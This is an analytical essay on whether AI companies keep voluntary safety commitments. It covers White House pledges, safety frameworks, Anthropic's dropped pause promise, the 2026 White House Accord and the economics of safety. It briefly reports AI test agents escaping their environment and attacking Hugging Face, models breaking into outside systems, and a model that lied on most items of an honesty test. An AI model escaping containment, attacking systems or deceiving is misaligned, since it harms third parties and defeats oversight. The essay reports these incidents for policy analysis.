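In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

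In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

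The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and Apple did worst with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Two extra months can hardly explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July signers were already doing. A good record may partly reflect which companies signed rather than any effect of signing, as with the IMF members that promised not to restrict payments.

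The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. But the study scores public disclosure, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons not to publish. Some of the eleven also barely develop models of their own. Still, at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

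Companies scored an average of 34 percent on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight showed no sign of having a reward scheme that covered AI. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low average, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models of that kind and passed automatically. Some commitments were also very vague. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

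### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. These frameworks are policies on how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Four companies had published one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025, by which time four more companies had joined the original sixteen.

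At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore published nothing ten months after the deadline. At most eleven can have published a complete framework on time, because Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft, made up largely of placeholders, by the deadline. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on cases collected by the watchdog group The Midas Project, that xAI's fuller version came six months late.

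Most frameworks link a dangerous capability to a response. OpenAI, for example, puts a model in its "High" category if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

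Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores don't only reflect an impossible standard. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful company with a short one.

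The frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company defines a limit, outsiders can't easily show that it has exceeded one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits.

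Some frameworks also let a company lower its safety standards when its rivals are less cautious. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose a framework forbids any model that would make a biological attack much easier than existing tools do. Once a rival releases a dangerous model, that model counts as an existing tool, and an equally dangerous one adds little risk. Standards could fall with each release even if every company followed its own rules.

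Whether a rival's new model affects a company's safety assessment depends on the wording of the company's commitment. OpenAI measures the help its models give with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model doesn't change the comparison. Meta considers whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and its AI would arguably no longer meet that test once a competitor's model could do the same.

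### Promises that stood in the way of a release

Gallagher describes three cases in which a framework seemed to require something inconvenient shortly before or after a launch.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. OpenAI benefited from its own interpretation of a rule it had written, although a managerialist would see an honest dispute about an unclear rule.

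The same month, Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. If so, Google may have kept its promise, but users couldn't check because no results had been published.

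xAI's case is the clearest. In August 2025 it set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The Midas Project looks for violations, so these cases do not show how often developers follow their frameworks. A company that quietly delayed a model to comply might go unnoticed.

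### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic still publishes reports on the risks from its models, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't show that the risks are low enough.

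An earlier promise in the policy had also disappeared. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later said it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original promise also covered detailed warning signs, which were still missing.

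Jared Kaplan justified the 2026 change by pointing to competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

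Karnofsky's argument deserves serious attention because it would also apply to a treaty. If a test result can stop a company's main product, everyone involved in the test has a reason to find that the model passed. Removing the consequence is one way to relieve that pressure. Anthropic could also have given the decision to someone outside the company, though this would not have solved its problem with competitors.

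The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle that follows from the competitive argument. When one developer loosens its commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives the others more reason to loosen theirs. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She thinks its policies had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as fraud.

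Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it. Gallagher observes that this left the detailed promises in a voluntary policy, while the document with legal force was vague. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed the thinner framework, but this would be close to paper compliance.

### The statement of November 2026

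On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

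Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the campaign attracted both people who want faster AI development and people who want to slow it down. It lists among the signatories the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

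The critics are right that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company's share prospectus also gives them some support, since it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. But this does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. It had the highest score of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues compared, though they assessed its policy before the company dropped the pause commitment.

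### The Accord

After several developers disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord at the end of September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that President Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord has four layers of controls and audits but originally had no dates. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

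| Layer | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking | announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | hire one by 31 December 2026 |
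| An independent committee of the board | aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines has passed yet, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on December 31 would have only a month before the board committee met, so the first reviews will probably rely heavily on what the companies' own teams tell the auditors.

The most detailed criticism comes from a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former official objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody could ever prove a breach. The companies use "will" only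 when promising to meet regularly to set standards. The article also argues that the Accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

This is slightly too harsh on the wording. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also describes each company as "committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The December dates are also easier to check, because a company either has an auditor by 31 December or doesn't. But the companies still only "will aim to" do the board review, in the White House wording quoted by CNA (2026).

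Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the Accord as a significant step because the leaders of every major American developer had made the same commitment. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he also called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. A common baseline would partly answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone. However, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, and the Accord covers no Chinese developer. The standards due in January are also internal, so they may have little in common if each company writes its own.

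The National Law Review considers the Accord more valuable as a model for later law. The signatories acknowledge that turning the four layers into regulation may make sense, and a general duty to have working controls and get them independently tested might stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. For now, companies can choose and pay their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, and need not publish the results.

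### Do companies keep the promises that cost them little?

One hypothesis is that developers keep promises that require little of them and break or withdraw those that require a lot. This table's estimates of how much each promise requires are rough judgements, and it is easy to call a promise demanding when we already know that a company dropped it.

| Promise | Likely cost of keeping it | What happened |
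|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | almost none, since it also advertises them | all 16 companies did |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information (2023) | very low | all 16 did |
| Share non-public safety information with the government (2023) | moderate | 2 of 16 showed that they did |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (2023) | low | average score of 34 percent |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | low, since companies write their own | at most 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
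| Hold back a model that lies too often (xAI) | a delayed or cancelled product | xAI released one and said the rule did not apply |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready (Anthropic) | possibly the company's position in the industry | Anthropic withdrew the promise |

The promises about sharing information fit the hypothesis best. Every company met the commitment formally by joining a consortium organised by a government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they did more to serve its purpose, through agreements that let officials test their models and gave the government information it could not get elsewhere.

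Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once had policies against military work, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually abandoned them and sought defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

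But many signatories apparently neither set up a reward scheme nor wrote a framework, though both cost a large company very little. Some may have lost interest after the announcement, since nobody had the job of reminding them.

Companies have also done expensive things that nobody forced them to do. Anthropic kept some restrictions on how the US Department of Defense could use its models, and by November 2026 it was in a legal battle with the administration over them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited the delayed release of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China as examples. Mowshowitz agrees that such steps were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take them in several cases.

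OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought talk of caution could also help OpenAI and Anthropic politically and with investors before they sold shares.

These examples count against the idea that developers never make serious sacrifices for safety. However, the companies seem to have decided to delay Mythos and pause training at the time, not because of promises made years before. A company that decides for itself when to hold back can choose a moment when doing so does it little harm. A company that has promised in advance may have to hold back when a rival is about to overtake it, which is when keeping the promise would matter most to a treaty's success.

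The record therefore supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. Developers have often reinterpreted or withdrawn promises that would stop a particular product or let a rival get ahead. Their record on promises that are easier to keep is mixed and may depend on whether anyone is watching.

On this view, the six signatories of the Accord will probably meet most of their deadlines. Forming a team and hiring an auditor cost little compared with training a frontier model, and the White House has announced the dates. Meeting the deadlines would be only weak evidence that the Accord works. A better test would come if an auditor found a serious fault just before a major release and the company's board had to decide whether to delay the release. The Accord does not require companies to publish audit reports, so outsiders might not find out that the board had faced this decision.

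## Does meeting safety standards pay, and whom does it pay?

A board that learns of a serious fault just before a release has to weigh the cost of delay against the cost of an accident. If careful companies generally earned more, developers would have a reason to keep a treaty's rules even where inspectors couldn't check. There is a decent case that care pays when it prevents ordinary failures, but a much weaker one for the disasters that a frontier-AI treaty would mainly be meant to prevent.

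### The commercial case for care

Companies that let AI agents handle money, code or customer records want agents that do what they are told. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares this to older business software, which vendors had to test and harden to "enterprise grade" before large organisations would rely on it. The comparison is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece, not a study of what buyers do. Reliability also differs from safety. A bank would soon notice if an agent deleted its records, but would have no reason to notice that the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

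Accidents can be expensive for the developer too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI then paused some of its training and stopped work on Astra, its next family of models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that selling shares to the public this year would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

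The setback to Astra was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's shares began trading the same month, even though it had also disclosed that its models broke into outside systems during tests. Such incidents evidently didn't keep investors away, although they might have lowered the price investors paid.

A reputation for safety may also help with hiring. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part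 of its lead for the sake of its mission, so if he is right, safety did not always pay, at least in the short run.

Liability gives developers another reason to take care, because courts can make a careless company pay for the harm it causes. Insurers could strengthen that reason by charging less to cover safer products, but some have begun to exclude AI instead. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) describes an optional clause, new in 2026, for the standard liability policies that American businesses buy. The clause excludes losses arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion it calls "absolute". Other policies may still cover some AI losses. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

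A business without insurance cover for AI failures has a reason to choose a safer model, or to insist that the developer accept responsibility for failures. But a blanket exclusion applies however safe the model is, so a developer can't get its customers cheaper insurance by making its model safer.

Developers could also be fined under the EU's AI Act, though the fines are too new for anyone to know how much they change companies' decisions.

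### What a disaster costs the company that causes it

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would cost society $20 trillion. To society, the safeguard is worth

0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion.

The company that would cause the disaster is worth $1 trillion. Courts could take everything it has, but no more than that. To its shareholders, the same safeguard is worth

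0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If the safeguard cost $5 billion, society as a whole would be $15 billion better off, but the shareholders would be $4 billion worse off. A company that considered only its shareholders would not buy the safeguard.

The gap is wider for smaller companies. A developer worth $20 billion would pay at most $20 million for the safeguard, even if its model were just as dangerous. The gap disappears for accidents that a company can fully pay for, provided courts hold it responsible. A safeguard that makes a $10 billion accident 10 percentage points less likely is then worth $1 billion both to society and to the trillion-dollar company. So a developer could sincerely want to prevent everyday failures, and profit from doing so, while spending far too little on preventing catastrophes.

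One objection is that the people who run companies would suffer or die in the disaster along with everyone else, so many of them may care about more than the share price. This probably explains some of the caution developers have shown. But an executive who expects a rival to build the same dangerous model anyway may see little point in holding back.

Delaying a release also costs a company more when its rivals don't delay theirs. Consider another safeguard that reduces the risk by the same amount and costs only $500 million, but delays a release by six weeks. If rivals wait too, the company loses perhaps $20 million a week in postponed sales. If they don't, it loses customers to them, and the loss rises to $200 million a week. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

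| | Rivals wait | Rivals do not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of six weeks' delay | $0.12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total cost | $0.62 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value to the company | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Does the company buy it? | yes | no |

An agreement that everyone will wait is enough to get companies to adopt the cheaper safeguard, but not the $5 billion one, which costs a company more than it gains even when nobody is racing. Governments would have to require the $5 billion safeguard or pay for it.

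Developers sometimes delay their work for safety without an agreement requiring it. In a late November post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A leading developer can evidently withstand some delay, though Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long.

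### What developers ask for

Developers say competition stops them from slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI then proposed an international organisation that could help slow development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

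Workers at several AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The tools would presumably include the verification methods that a treaty needs.

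The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of the staff that each listed on LinkedIn. Most employees didn't sign, though we can't tell from that what they think. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, but Elon Musk's xAI did not.

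Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

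Within hours Altman wrote "I agree with Dario" and promised the same access for evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much weaker restraint than slowing research, because a developer could still use an unreleased model to build its successor.

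Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, welcomed the proposal. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for American legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

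### Equal burdens or fewer rivals?

These executives may mean what they say. A company that would buy the cheaper safeguard if its rivals waited should welcome a law that makes those rivals wait. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every AI regulation, which fits this explanation. An executive who only wanted to protect his company would more likely have asked for immunity in return for accepting the rules.

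Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that would mainly hurt their competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to meet heavy requirements. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Few start-ups could spend $200 million a year on evaluation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's decades-old argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

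The executives' proposals tend to suit their businesses. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares several from July. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all kinds of developers, defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, wanted mandatory testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese developers make powerful open models. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter supporting open models, though Willison notes that the company says it has never advocated banning them.

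Both motives can operate in the same company, as they probably did at DuPont, which supported limits on CFCs when it could also profit from the substitutes. Asking whom a particular rule would restrict is more useful than trying to separate the motives. A speed limit on automated AI research would restrict the leading developers most. Audits with a high fixed cost would burden small companies most, unless the law exempted them, as California's largely does. Export controls on chips mainly restrict Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them.

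Musk's support is some evidence against a cartel, because a slowdown could make it harder for xAI to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. A better test of any company's motives is whether it still supports a bill after legislators have tightened the requirements on that company. If true, the Center for AI Safety's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken state bills would count against Anthropic on this test.

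### When chemical companies regulated themselves

Developers who want common standards could also write and run them without waiting for governments. The American chemical industry tried this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public blamed the whole industry, so even careful companies suffered. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

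The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it didn't specify how far companies had to reduce pollution. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but, as of 2000, had never done so.

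King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members of the program. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly.

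The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although this test depended on the few companies that joined or left after the start. Members still improved, since the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

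Companies may have joined because they were struggling to clean up, rather than made slow progress because of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead its owner to join, but it should not directly change emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

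Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent, which would cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The method assumes that learning to pollute less at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for a company to do so at another. They tested this assumption indirectly, but it is debatable.

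Membership could make pollution worse by reducing outside pressure. King and Lenox compare the programme to a smokescreen, because companies that had all adopted the same codes looked alike to the public. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The studies cover earlier years, so they don't show whether these changes helped.

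Self-regulation apparently worked better in the American nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed it. The industry's own inspectors twice passed their findings to the regulator, which shut down a plant in one case. Nuclear companies were also few and faced little competition, whereas frontier developers are few but compete fiercely. The White House Accord gives developers auditors but sets no penalties, so the chemical programme may be the better guide to how the accord will work.

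### How a treaty could make compliance pay

If all developers faced the same rules, none would fall behind by waiting while its rivals continued. American companies can't safely agree on such rules among themselves, because courts might treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement to restrict output. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Holland & Knight found existing exemptions offer only partial protection, and that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. A treaty would largely avoid this problem because each government would impose the limits by law, but it would have to bind both American and Chinese developers.

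Treaty members could tie access to their markets to verification. Suppose a developer may sell in member countries only if it has the $5 billion safeguard, and those sales would bring it $10 billion in profit. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of discovering that the safeguard is missing, a developer that skips it loses $5 billion in profit on average, plus the $1 billion that the safeguard was already worth to it. That $6 billion loss is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer is better off buying it. If the chance of discovery is only 30 percent, the average loss falls to $4 billion and the developer is better off cheating.

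Like the EU's rules, this would do little about military projects or models that a developer keeps for its own research. Those would need direct limits and inspections.

There is good reason to keep companies liable even when they comply with the rules, because liability could help with dangers that the rules don't mention. But raising damages adds no deterrence for a company that would already lose everything in a disaster. Fines for a missing safeguard avoid this problem, because regulators can collect them before any disaster, while the company can still pay. Governments could also agree to compensate each other for harm that their companies cause. A large state can pay more than a company can, and the agreement would give it a stronger reason to supervise its developers. The United States and China would probably resist such an open-ended promise.

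The treaty could also allow chip sales to data centres where inspectors can verify how the buyer uses the chips. Under export controls, chip sellers lose money when they comply. If sales depended on verification, sellers would want the monitoring to work. A site with 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3.1 billion to the seller at the draft treaty's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip. A Chinese buyer would gain chips that it cannot now legally import, and could lose later deliveries if it cheated. Such sales would also partly answer the Chinese complaint that a slowdown is a way to keep China behind.

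The buyer would keep the chips if the treaty collapsed. To limit that risk, sales could start small and grow as the monitoring proved reliable. Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips and supports three bills in Congress to that end. The New Indian Express describes a game-theory study by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that gives some reason to doubt that tighter controls would be enough. In the study's model, a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The result depends on a simple two-player model, but sharing evidence about accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face would be an easy way to act on it.
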